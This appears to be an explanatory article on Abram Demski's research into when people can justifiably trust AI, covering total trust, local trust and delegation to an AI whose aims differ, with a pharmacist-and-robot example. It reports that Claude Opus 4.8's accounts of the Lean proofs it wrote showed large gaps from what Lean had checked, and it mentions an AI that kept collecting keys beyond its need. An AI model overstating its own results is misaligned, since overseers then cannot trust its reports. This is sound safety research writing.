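Demski has since moved away from perfecting decision theory and towards work closer to what AI companies do. *Abram Demski*, which describes the projects he supervises at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, sets out the new model. One logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

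The work builds on a condition that philosophers call total trust. One person totally trusts another if learning that the other's estimate of a quantity is at least a certain amount would make their own estimate at least that high. Someone who totally trusts the weather service and hears that it expects at least two inches of rain will expect at least two inches too. If this holds for every quantity, they should be happy to let the service make any decision for them, provided that it shares their goals. *Local Trust* describes a narrower version in which people defer to the service about rain and use their own judgement about everything else.

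The proviso about wanting the same things is the difficult part for AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that when values differ, trusting somebody's estimates is not enough reason to let them decide, so people have to weigh a machine's better knowledge against its different aims. Suppose a pharmacist picks the best delivery plan on 80 days out of 100. A robot can identify the best plan on 98 days, but on 10 of those its target favours another plan, so it picks the best one on 88. The pharmacist would do better to leave the choice to the robot, unless the robot's mistakes on those 10 days are much worse than the pharmacist's own. If the target favoured another plan on 25 of the 98 days, the robot would pick the best one on only 73, fewer than the pharmacist's 80.

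In practice the pharmacist may not know whether the number is 10 or 25. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* criticises earlier economic models of delegation for assuming that people know how the other party is biased, which is unrealistic for AI. It adds that handing over a decision can change which options are available. For instance, a robot that can reach wards at night can choose plans the pharmacist never had, including bad ones.

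The progress note *what comes with cheap math*, part of an investigation of when people can justifiably trust AI, describes an attempt to extend these results to logical inductors. Its author and a collaborator, Anson Berns, did most of the work by talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote proofs for Lean to check. The author was studying the ordinary mathematical versions and had not yet read the Lean proofs or the formal statements of the theorems, so for the time being the work relied on the AI's account of what it had proved. Several times they had found large gaps between that account and what Lean had checked, and the author expected to find more.

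The note acknowledges the model's other limits. The model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, where an AI's forecast helps to bring about what it forecasts. It also covers only whether people have given the AI the right target, not whether training has made the AI pursue it. It would therefore not cover the program that kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every box.
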